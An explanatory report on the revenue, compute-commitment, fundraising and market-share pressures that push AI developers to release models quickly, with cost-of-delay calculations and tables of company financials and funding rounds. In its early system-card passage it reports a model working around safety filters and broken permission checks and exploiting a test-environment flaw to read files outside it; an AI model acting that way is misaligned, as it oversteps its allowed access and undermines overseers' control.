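# Revenue, fundraising and market-share pressures on AI developers to release models quickly

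## What a developer gains and gives up by releasing a model

Release pressure is the commercial incentive for an AI developer to put a new model on sale sooner than it otherwise would. Companies such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) train large general-purpose models at great expense and earn money by selling access to them. A company with a newly trained model can sell it at once, show what it can do without selling it, or keep it for its own staff.

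Release means making a model available to paying customers or the general public. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, whether or not anyone outside can use it. The release lag is the time between the first internal use and the release. Many writers reserve "internal deployment" for systems that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as writing training code or evaluating other models, even if customers have it too. The wider sense fits the subject better because a developer keeps using a model internally after releasing it.

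### From training to release

Developers first pretrain a model to predict text from a very large body of data, then shape it into a usable assistant in post-training. They save copies, called snapshots, along the way, and employees may start working with one before training is over. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff widely used the company's Mythos model during the later stages of its development. After training, developers test a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and outside evaluators often test it too. Some models then go into a limited preview for chosen partners. Release, if it happens, is the last step.

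Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the technical document that accompanied their launch on September 1, traces one model through these stages. The training data run to June 2026. Anthropic did most of the testing itself, but outside evaluators also tried different versions of the model, and Anthropic used their findings in deciding to launch. Monitoring of internal use revealed rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks. An outside partner saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and launched the same model in two forms. The general public got Fable 5.1, which has filters against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted users got Mythos 5.1, which has looser filters.

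A developer can release a model on different dates in different regions. GovAI, a research organisation, examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Its paper *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* reports that the companies sometimes released new models late in Europe or not at all.

### Developing, demonstrating and releasing

An AI company can be fast in three separate ways, which discussions of "speed" often conflate. It develops quickly if the capability of its best model rises quickly, whether or not that model has been released. It demonstrates quickly if it soon gives a capability demonstration, which shows the public what the model can do. It releases quickly if its release lag is short.

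*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models the difference between development and release as a game between two firms. Each firm's capability is the running total of its past development speeds. In one version of the game, new capability becomes visible and starts to earn profit only after a fixed lag, so a firm can develop at full speed while its rival sees, and its customers pay for, an older state of its technology.

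A developer can also show what a model can do without releasing it. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, another of its models, which had reached gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, was still months from release. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page document in April 2026 on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public.

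Judging development speed from releases alone can therefore be misleading. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated in November 2026 that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before (AP, 2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). He argues that someone looking only at public models could still claim that there was a single jump at Mythos and the pace was otherwise unchanged, but that data from internal models rule this out.

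### How a developer's money moves

A company pays the large expense of training a model before its first sale. Delaney and Acharya put the cost of the biggest training runs at close to $1 billion in 2025. The company also has the ongoing expense of serving customers, which rises with use because every answer takes time on a chip.

Customers pay in two main ways. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so a heavy user may cost the company more than they pay. Businesses that build a model into their own software commonly pay a usage fee, which depends on how much text the model reads and writes. The company's margin is its revenue minus the cost of running the model for customers. The company uses this margin to pay for salaries, research and the next training run, and investors cover any shortfall by buying shares.

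A hypothetical developer takes in $1 billion a month and spends $500 million on serving customers and $1.5 billion on everything else, so it loses $1 billion a month. With $12 billion in the bank, it can operate for 12 months at that rate, a period called its runway. Its run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, is also $12 billion, though companies calculate this figure differently and it excludes costs. If investors put in $10 billion at a post-money valuation of $100 billion (the company's value including the new money), they receive a tenth of the company. At a lower valuation, the founders and earlier investors would have to give up a larger share for the same sum.

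Suppose this developer has a new model ready that would add $200 million a month in revenue and $100 million a month in serving costs. Delaying its release by a month would cost the developer $100 million in forgone margin. This is much less than the new model's total earnings would be, because the old model keeps selling in the meantime. It equals about three days of the company's losses. If that were the whole cost, a well-funded developer could wait quite easily.

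### The cost of delay

It is seldom the whole cost. The cost of delay is everything a developer loses by releasing a model one month later, and waiting that month pays if

T + E > M + V + R + C + P

On the left, T is the gain from another month of testing and E the gain from another month in which nobody else has the model. The terms on the right are the five pressures towards early release:

- M is the lost margin, which the company needs to pay for computing power, often under contracts it has already signed.
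- V is the loss in fundraising if investors value the company lower because they cannot see its latest capability.
- R is the loss in recruiting if researchers would rather join, or stay with, a company whose work is visibly ahead.
- C is the value of customers who settle with a competitor during the month and are then expensive to win back.
- P is any further loss if a rival launches first and takes the attention that the model would have had.

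Only M is close to a figure that would appear in a company's accounts. The comparison still helps to clarify which pressures an argument for release depends on. A capability demonstration, for instance, may provide much of V and R but none of M, so a company that mainly needs to impress investors has less reason to release than one that needs sales. The terms also change from month to month. T tends to shrink as testers find the more obvious faults, and P can rise suddenly on news that a competitor is nearly ready.

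The lag between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, bears on M and C. The research group Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. If open models improve at the same pace whatever the closed developer does, delaying a release by a month uses up about a quarter of the time in which customers have no freely available equivalent. That condition is doubtful because makers of open models can learn from a closed model's outputs once it is released, in which case the delay slows them down too.

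The comparison also covers only what matters to the developer, so T includes harm to other people only so far as the developer expects to pay for it or cares about it. Fudenberg and Koh explicitly apply the same restriction in their game, where a disaster matters to the firms only because it ends their profits. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms counted any of the loss to society. A developer can therefore find that waiting is not worthwhile even when everyone else would be better off if it waited.

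### Reasons to hold a model back

Safety is the reason developers give most openly for delaying a release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available because the model could, on its own, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Developers can compromise when the problems are less serious. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic set its cybersecurity filters to block some harmless requests while it kept working on making the filters more accurate. In effect, the company accepted a somewhat worse product so that it could release the model earlier.

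Exclusive use of a model is worth more the better the model is at AI research. Delaney and Acharya ask why a company would give competitors the tools that speed up its own work. Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview, a company figure that Charnock and colleagues cite. E should not include the full gain, because Anthropic's employees keep the model after a release. The company loses only the advantage of having a model its rivals lack.

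Release also exposes a model to distillation, in which a rival queries the model at scale and trains a cheaper one on its outputs. One participant in the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep their largest models private and sell smaller versions distilled from them. The participant thought rivals would otherwise distill the largest models, which also cost too much to serve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, which the company released on June 9, describes filters that detect attempts at distillation and at frontier model development. Anthropic says the second filter is meant to avoid speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. If such filters work, a company can sell a model widely while limiting how rivals can use it, which weakens the case for delaying release.

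Computing power is the remaining constraint, because a chip cannot serve customers and train the next model at the same time. A developer with no chips to spare must take capacity for a new product from research or from existing customers, so M is smaller than demand for the model would suggest.

### How long release lags are

Developers do not report release lags in any standard way. The best-documented intervals, from Delaney and colleagues and from Anthropic's own launch document for Fable 5.1, start and stop at different events:

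| Model | Start | End | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Internal use and safety testing | Public launch | About six months |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | METR's access for testing | Public launch | Three weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Early version available to staff, February 24, 2026 | Announcement and access for partners, April 7, 2026 | Six weeks |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Latest training data, June 2026 | Public launch, September 1, 2026 | Two to three months |

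Of these figures, only the one for GPT-4 is strictly a release lag. The GPT-5 figure is a minimum, since OpenAI's staff may have had the model for longer. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to partners. The public first got a model of its class with Fable 5, fifteen weeks after Anthropic's employees had the early version, and its cybersecurity abilities were blocked. The Fable 5.1 figure is probably close to a maximum, because it also includes the last part of training.

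Delaney and colleagues conclude that the internal-only period has shortened since GPT-4, but acknowledge that its exact length is often unknown. Six months of internal use for one model and three weeks of outside testing for another are weak evidence of a trend. The blogger miclchen warns in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled with AI help, that developers often do not disclose how long outside evaluators had access to a model, and that access seven days before launch does not mean seven days of evaluation.

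For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluator METR had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16. According to a third-party summary of the full text, METR found none of them significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of May 19. Any large lead the internal models had in late winter was therefore public knowledge two or three months later. But a model can be publicly documented without going on sale, as Mythos Preview was in April. The result therefore puts an upper limit on how long these companies kept a capability secret, but is weaker evidence of how long they kept it off the market.

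The public evidence is weaker for later in the year. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. If the estimate that the pace of progress has doubled is right, the same delay before release now hides about twice as much progress as it did a year earlier, so a six-week head start for a company's own staff is worth about as much as a twelve-week one was then.

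Researchers disagree about whether the lag will stay unchanged. Of the 20 participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public deployment. Participants thought some forces would push such models out anyway, including leaks by insiders, a culture of boasting about capabilities, and the need to make money from the models.

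## Revenue to pay for computing power

Losing a month's margin matters more to AI developers because they mostly cannot cut their spending to match. They agree to buy computing power, or compute, years before they use it. Under these contracts, called compute commitments, a developer often owes the money whether or not it uses the chips. The developer's customers promise it far less. It therefore has to pay fixed bills from sales it has not yet made, and a better model is one of the main ways to win those sales.

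Anthropic has published the most detail about this. In October 2026 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company gives the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. The filing included accounts to the end of June. A week later, Anthropic added its third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

### Fixed bills and flexible customers

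Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. About 80% ($13.1 billion) came from businesses that pay by usage. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many customers' contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering large customers lower prices for multi-year deals with a minimum spend. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than its revenue for the second quarter.

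So far customers have used this freedom to spend more. Net revenue retention compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier. Anthropic's was about 900% at the end of September, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The company has not yet had a sudden loss of customers, but it remains a risk.

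Kahn estimates that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of the year and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. The research figure looks too high, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a smaller total for all of Anthropic's computing in the same six months. That total fits better with Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026), which reports compute costs of $5.6 billion in the second quarter and says that revenue already exceeded compute costs in the first. The $9.7 billion may include other research expenses, such as salaries. Serving customers is a small part of the total under either estimate, so sales are mostly paying for the development of later models.

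Anthropic says in its S-1 that it needs more customers and must "expand revenue rapidly in order to generate the cash flows necessary" to pay what it has promised. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in an S-1, so this statement is weak evidence on its own, but the size and timing of the payments support it.

### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ by a factor of two, mainly because they count different contracts. Tully's total is the lowest because it excludes commitments the company can cancel. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) gives a round figure for all the commitments in the October filing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives the newest and highest total, from the November amendment, and breaks it down.

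| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $441 billion | The 70% that Anthropic cannot cancel of seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion | Tully |
| At least $475 billion | Future purchases of computing from cloud providers | Kahn |
| Up to $750 billion | The same purchases plus leases of computing chips | Kahn |
| Roughly $800 billion | All compute commitments, as of the October filing | Mowshowitz |
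| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September 30 | EconoTimes |

The last total excludes the $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts that do not fix a dollar amount.

Almost half of the $895.4 billion is due between 2031 and 2045, so the payment dates matter more than the total. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months from October 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, so at that rate the next year's commitments would use up all its revenue. It owes about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. If the payments after the first year are spread evenly, they average $116 billion a year through 2030.

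Anthropic would need 1.7 times its third-quarter rate of revenue to cover those later payments alone. It would need revenue of roughly $240 billion a year to keep earning about two dollars for each dollar spent on compute, as it did in the second quarter. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, also concludes that the company needs hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recoup this spending.

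Anthropic could avoid some of this risk by renting computing power only when it needs it, but that is expensive. In the third quarter it used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. The company gives this as a main reason its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third. Multi-year contracts lower the price of each chip-hour, but the company cannot reduce what it owes under them if sales disappoint.

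### OpenAI's larger losses

OpenAI's figures come from press reports of what it has told investors, and they are less consistent. Its revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, partly because of demand for its newer models, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) gives an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the same quarter, while *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* figure of $13.5 billion. Both loss figures exceed the quarter's revenue.

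| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the second quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Third-quarter operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion |
| Cash flow | $3.45 billion gained in the first half of 2026 | $45 billion spent, expected for all of 2026 |
| Compute commitments through 2030 | $447.5 billion | $750 billion |

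The cash figure for OpenAI comes from The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), which adds that the company is on track to use another $40 billion in 2027. The commitments figure is the least certain because it comes from a minor outlet, in Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). OpenAI's compute target, which is easier to cut than a signed contract, has also changed. The company gave investors a target of $600 billion in February and $856 billion in July, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

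If the $750 billion is about right, OpenAI has promised to spend some 19 times its current annual revenue by the end of 2030. For Anthropic, the multiple is under seven. OpenAI's plans therefore assume fast growth. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) describes projected revenue of more than two and a half times the third-quarter rate. Such forecasts can be badly wrong even over short periods. Landymore notes that in October OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

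### What a month's delay costs

Suppose that a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration. Second-quarter revenue was $11.555 billion, or $3.85 billion a month, so a month's delay costs

0.10 × $3.85 billion ≈ $0.39 billion

At third-quarter revenue, a month's delay costs $0.57 billion. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash on hand at $131 billion. At second-quarter revenue, a month's delay costs 0.3% of that cash, and six months' delay less than 2%.

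The same assumption gives OpenAI a loss of $0.33 billion a month. OpenAI has much less room for error, but it is using about $3.75 billion of cash a month, so the delay costs it less than three days' spending. One late model would contribute very little if OpenAI ran out of money.

These figures are lost revenue, but the M in the comparison of costs and benefits is lost margin. Serving customers cost Anthropic about 15% of revenue in the first half of the year, and subtracting that reduces the $0.39 billion to $0.33 billion. This deduction is right only if Anthropic avoids those serving costs by waiting. Some of its contracts are take-or-pay, so it pays for a minimum amount of capacity even if the chips sit idle. If it has already set aside chips for the new model, waiting saves nothing on them, although its researchers may be able to use them in the meantime. Fixed commitments can therefore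 raise the cost of delay as well as increase the need for revenue.

The calculation also assumes that a delay costs one month's extra sales and that revenue then catches up completely. It would cost much more if it pushed all later growth back by a month. Let R(t) be monthly revenue t months from now. After a one-month delay the company earns R(t − 1) in month t, so its loss over a year is

[R(1) − R(0)] + [R(2) − R(1)] + … + [R(12) − R(11)] = R(12) − R(0)

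If revenue would have doubled over the year from its third-quarter average of $5.65 billion a month, the loss is $5.65 billion, ten times the simpler estimate at the same level of revenue.

Anthropic has some reason to think this way, since it attributes its growth over the past year to model and product releases that expanded usage. But the scenario is extreme because it assumes no growth until one model is released, when customers also spend more as they find new uses for the models they have. Even so, $5.65 billion would be only about 4% of the cash on hand.

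### Solvency, growth or market share

A shortage of cash cannot explain much urgency at Anthropic in 2026. The company brought in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, and by September 30 it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its share sale in November raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*), though some of that may belong to existing shareholders who sold.

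If revenue instead stalled at $68 billion a year for a long time, it would almost cover the commitments due by September 2027. After that, payments of $116 billion a year would leave an annual gap of $48 billion, before salaries or any other expense. The September reserves would cover that gap for about three years. Other expenses would shorten that period, and money from the share sale or cancelled contracts would lengthen it. A series of models that customers did not want could cause such a stall, but one late model would not.

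The pressure on Anthropic is mainly to keep growing. It has already ordered enough computing power for a company several times its present size, and it needs the customers to pay for it. Growth also matters to its lenders. Epoch AI explains that a long lease fixes what Anthropic owes, but investors in a data center must still judge whether it will pay. Anthropic has grown fast but lacks a long record of stable cash flow, so investors would ordinarily charge more for the risk. Google and Broadcom, which benefit when more of Google's TPU chips are used, help reassure investors, who have more evidence that those two companies can honor their commitments. Sustained strong sales would give lenders more evidence about Anthropic itself, but a single strong month would add little.

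Market share is harder to separate from growth. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to how good its models were compared with competitors'. Users disliked several of its Opus models, Fable had data retention problems, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that usage dips seasonally in the third quarter. If he is right about quality, the value of a release depends on what competitors are selling at the time, and the 10% in the example could be far too low for a company that has fallen behind.

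Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined revenue was about 63% in both the second and third quarters. Its share had stopped growing, but the figures do not show OpenAI taking share from it in the third quarter. Whether a lost customer comes back once the better model arrives depends on how hard it is to switch, which these totals do not measure.

### Contracts that can end early

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in commitments is in contracts that have termination rights or that take effect only if certain conditions are met. Excluding these contracts leaves about $682 billion.

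Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centers, $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to SpaceX's S-1 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The payments would total more than $40 billion, but either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Once notice is possible, Anthropic's firm obligation is three months' payments, or $3.75 billion.

Cancelling would help in a slump, but it would save little at first because the first payments under most of the conditional contracts are some way off. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) expect only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion to fall due by the end of September 2027. Anthropic also has two agreements with SpaceX, which Cape Fear treat separately, and the earliest dates for giving notice on them are in January and March 2027. Together they are worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

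The other limit is that SpaceX can cancel too. Cape Fear Advisors point out that Anthropic could lose this capacity before the long-term replacements are ready. Its bill would then be smaller, but it would also have fewer chips to earn money with. A right to cancel helps a company survive a fall in sales but does little to help it grow.

### Older models and the suspension of June 2026

A US government order in June 2026 provided a rough test of how far sales of older models can make up for a missing new one. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer and kept selling its others, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Access began to return on July 1, according to Stanciuc's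 *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026).

Anthropic's newest public model was therefore available for only a few days of the second quarter. Revenue still more than doubled that quarter, and the company made its first operating profit. Older models can support very fast growth, at least for a while.

The episode cannot show how much more Anthropic would have earned with Fable 5 on sale. If the model was worth 10% of revenue, the suspension cost the company about $0.2 billion, too little to detect in a quarter when revenue rose by almost $7 billion. Customers had also barely begun to use the model, so few can have depended on it. The loss might have been much larger if the suspension had lasted longer or if a competitor had launched something better in the meantime.

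Growth then slowed in the third quarter, even though Fable 5 was back on sale. This was partly because contractual discounts and price cuts on new model versions reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. That is $200 million a month, or half of the gain assumed in the worked example. A new model can increase usage but earn less per unit, so delaying its release loses less revenue than the increase in usage would suggest.

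### When there are too few chips

A new model increases sales only if the developer has the chips to run it. Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter suggests that it wanted to use more computing power than its long-term capacity provided, though some of that demand may have come from its own researchers.

Higher chip prices alone would not remove the reason to release a model. If serving customers costs 15% of revenue at normal compute prices, doubling those prices raises the share to 30%. The developer would still keep $0.27 billion of the extra $0.39 billion in monthly revenue after serving costs.

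But if a developer can't get more chips at any price, a new model has to take computing power from research or older models. It then adds revenue only to the extent that customers pay more per hour of chip time than they did before. They might do so because the new model sells at a higher price or needs less computation for each answer. A larger model that needs more computation could even reduce revenue. A developer in this position loses little by waiting until new capacity arrives, and the best release date may be the day a data center opens.

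## Company valuations and the timing of capability demonstrations

A month's lost sales are a small cost for a developer with as much cash as Anthropic, but a lower valuation while it is selling shares can cost far more. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, so the new investors received 6.7% of the company. If the valuation had been 10% lower, they would have received 7.5%. The difference would have cost existing shareholders about $6.5 billion, or about seventeen times the $0.39 billion in sales lost to a month's delay in the earlier example.

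The cost of a low valuation depends heavily on when the company next sells shares. A company that does not plan to sell any for six months loses little from a low valuation today, provided that investors learn about its new model before the sale.

### Why investors rely on signals

Investors cannot take a developer's word that its unreleased model is excellent, because a developer with a mediocre model would say the same. *Job Market Signaling* (1973), by the economist Michael Spence, analyses a similar problem, in which employers can see applicants' degrees but not their ability. In Spence's model, a degree can be informative even if studying teaches nothing useful, provided that less able people find it harder to get one and so decide it isn't worth the effort.

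Suppose a developer gains G if investors believe that its model is strong. Sending some signal costs a developer with a strong model S and a developer with a weak model W. The signal separates the two if

S < G < W

A polished video costs a strong developer and a weak one about the same, so investors learn very little from it. A strong developer might spend a few million dollars on computing power to solve new problems set by outsiders, which a weak developer could not solve however much it spent.

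Once developers with strong models routinely demonstrate them, investors start to assume that a developer that stays quiet has nothing to show. A company with a strong model then hurts its valuation by staying quiet, even if it has a good reason to. This is the main way valuations create pressure to demonstrate capabilities.

The model applies best to investors who have no other source of information. A fund about to invest $1 billion can ask to try an unreleased AI system under a confidentiality agreement, an option that smaller investors and the general public don't have.

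### Money paid in stages

Venture investors also protect themselves by paying in instalments. Paul Gompers's *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (1995), a study of 794 venture-backed companies, found that funding rounds were more frequent in industries with few physical assets and heavy research spending, where it is hard to recover money from a failed company. Investors can stop funding a company at each new round, so founders need progress to show by then.

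Founders may respond by making short-term results look better so that investors do not abandon the project. Francesca Cornelli and Oved Yosha call this window dressing in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (2003). To discourage it, they propose convertible debt, a loan that the investor can exchange for shares. Exaggerated results make the investor more likely to convert, which leaves the founder with a smaller stake in the company.

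*Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026) attributes most of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026 to a charge related to its convertible notes. The notes probably did little to discourage window dressing by then, since Mowshowitz describes them as already converted in practice.

Staged funding gives investors the most power when a company is about to run out of money. Anthropic raised money every three to six months between March 2025 and May 2026, but it did not need to. Mowshowitz calculates that by October it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. If investors had refused another round, Anthropic would have had to grow more slowly but would not have closed. OpenAI spends cash much faster and is closer to the companies that Gompers studied.

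### Demonstration, release or revenue

A developer chooses the tasks in a demonstration and can use far more computing power on each answer than a customer would pay for. A release is harder to fake because anyone can test the model on their own work. Revenue is even better evidence that the model is useful, but it arrives later, and a company can temporarily inflate it with discounts.

Investors' public statements mostly point to revenue. GIC (2026), the Singaporean fund that co-led Anthropic's February round, described the company as the market leader in enterprise AI. In its announcement of the May round, Anthropic gave its run-rate revenue and quoted four lead investors. Two talked about businesses adopting Claude, and one about the company's culture and commercial momentum. The fourth, Marc Stad of Dragoneer, called the technological progress "breathtaking". None of the four mentioned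 Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was still withholding from the public.

Companies choose what goes into such announcements, so the omission is only weak evidence that Mythos did not matter. Investors may also have expected Mythos to bring in revenue later. On the same day as the round, Anthropic said it expected to offer Mythos-class models to all customers within weeks.

Investors have some questions that demonstrating a better model does not answer. In June, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, scored Anthropic on the issues its prospectus would need to settle. It warned that a risk premium would remain in the share price unless the company had a credible plan for using several suppliers after 2029. It also wanted to know how much control the founders would keep.

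### Rounds and releases in 2025 and 2026

The table lists the main private funding rounds of three developers up to May 2026, with the major models each developer released or demonstrated before each round. It leaves out small models, minor updates and sales of staff shares.

| Company and date of round | Amount | Post-money valuation | Main releases and demonstrations since the previous round (or since January 2025) | Days since the latest |
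|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 3, 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 24) | 7 |
| Anthropic, September 2, 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Claude 4 (May 22), Opus 4.1 (August 5) | 28 |
| Anthropic, February 12, 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | Sonnet 4.5 (September 29), Opus 4.5 (November 24), Opus 4.6 (February 5) | 7 |
| Anthropic, May 28, 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Sonnet 4.6 (February 17), Mythos Preview demonstration (April 7), Opus 4.7 (April 16), Opus 4.8 (May 28) | 0 |
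| OpenAI, March 31, 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | o3-mini (January 31), GPT-4.5 (February 27), GPT-4o image generation (March 25) | 6 |
| OpenAI, March 31, 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | o3 (April 16), mathematics olympiad demonstration (July 19), GPT-5 (August 7), GPT-5.1 (November 12), GPT-5.2 (December 11), GPT-5.4 (March 5) | 26 |
| xAI, July 1, 2025 | $10 billion, half of it debt | Not disclosed | Grok 3 (February 17) | 134 |
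| xAI, January 6, 2026 | $20 billion | About $230 billion, according to press reports | Grok 4 (July 9), Grok 4.1 (November 17) | 50 |

Anthropic releases and demonstrates models so often that a funding round would usually fall within a month of one of these events by chance. Between February 24, 2025 and May 28, 2026, 86% of days were within four weeks of one of the company's ten listed releases and demonstrations.

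A narrower window, made up of the day of a release or demonstration and the seven days after it, covers only 16% of those days but includes three of Anthropic's four funding round announcements. If the four announcements had fallen on random days, at least three would land in this window about 1.4% of the time. This figure overstates the evidence because the window was chosen after looking at the dates, and because someone else might count different models as major. OpenAI announced one of its two rounds within a week of a listed release, and xAI announced neither of its two within a week of one.

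Even if funding announcements do tend to fall close to model releases, that would not show which date the company moved. A company can delay announcing a funding round until a model is out, which does not shorten safety testing. Fundraising creates release pressure only if the company launches a model earlier because a round is coming.

Investors agree terms before a round is announced, so the announcement date is also a poor guide to when they decided. Large cloud companies had already committed $15 billion of Anthropic's May round. The investors in that round cannot have waited to see how the public received Opus 4.8, which came out the day the round was announced. Reports differ even on the month of OpenAI's 2026 round. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation*, reports that it closed in March, while Windows Report's *Anthropic Hits $965 Billion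 Valuation* places the announcement in April.

The best evidence of deliberate timing would be a company's own launch plans. If managers moved a launch to an earlier date after scheduling a funding round, and this left testers with less time, the evidence would be fairly clear. A statistical test could compare planned and actual launch dates across many models. If companies time launches to help fundraising, launches should run ahead of plan, or slip less, when a company is about to raise money. The effect should be weaker at a developer such as Google, which can pay for its models with profits from other businesses. Researchers would need to decide in advance which models to include and how long a period before each funding round to study, and date each round by when investors agreed the price.

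### Anthropic's rise from $380 billion to $965 billion

Anthropic's valuation rose by $585 billion in the fifteen weeks between its February and May rounds. The company demonstrated Mythos Preview about halfway through that period, but the demonstration may not explain the rise, because revenue grew even faster than the valuation. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) gives run-rate revenue of $14 billion for February, and the company reported more than $47 billion in May.

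| Date | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $5 billion | 37 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 |
| November 2026 (public listing) | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |

If investors had paid February's multiple of 27 in May, Anthropic would have been worth about $1.28 trillion, so revenue growth is more than enough to account for the increase in valuation. The November figure is not quite comparable because it uses third-quarter revenue multiplied by four, which is probably lower than the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

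The Mythos demonstration could still have raised Anthropic's valuation. Multiples usually fall as a company grows, since a large company cannot keep growing as fast, and Anthropic's might have fallen further without the demonstration. At 18 times revenue, for instance, the company would have been worth $846 billion. As a rough comparison, the multiple fell by about a quarter between September and February, before Anthropic had shown Mythos, and by about a quarter again between February and May. Subtracting the newly invested cash from each valuation makes little difference. This comparison shows no effect of the demonstration on what investors paid per dollar of revenue, although a single comparison could easily miss one.

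Releases probably mattered more because they brought in revenue. Data Phoenix reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had passed $2.5 billion in run-rate revenue by February. That revenue came from models customers could use, which did not include Mythos.

### Mythos Preview as a withheld demonstration

Anthropic said it was withholding Mythos because of the model's hacking abilities, and would release it widely only once it had better safeguards. Meanwhile, it let selected organisations use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Nolan adds that *Fortune* had revealed the model's existence in March, so Anthropic did not fully control when investors heard about it.

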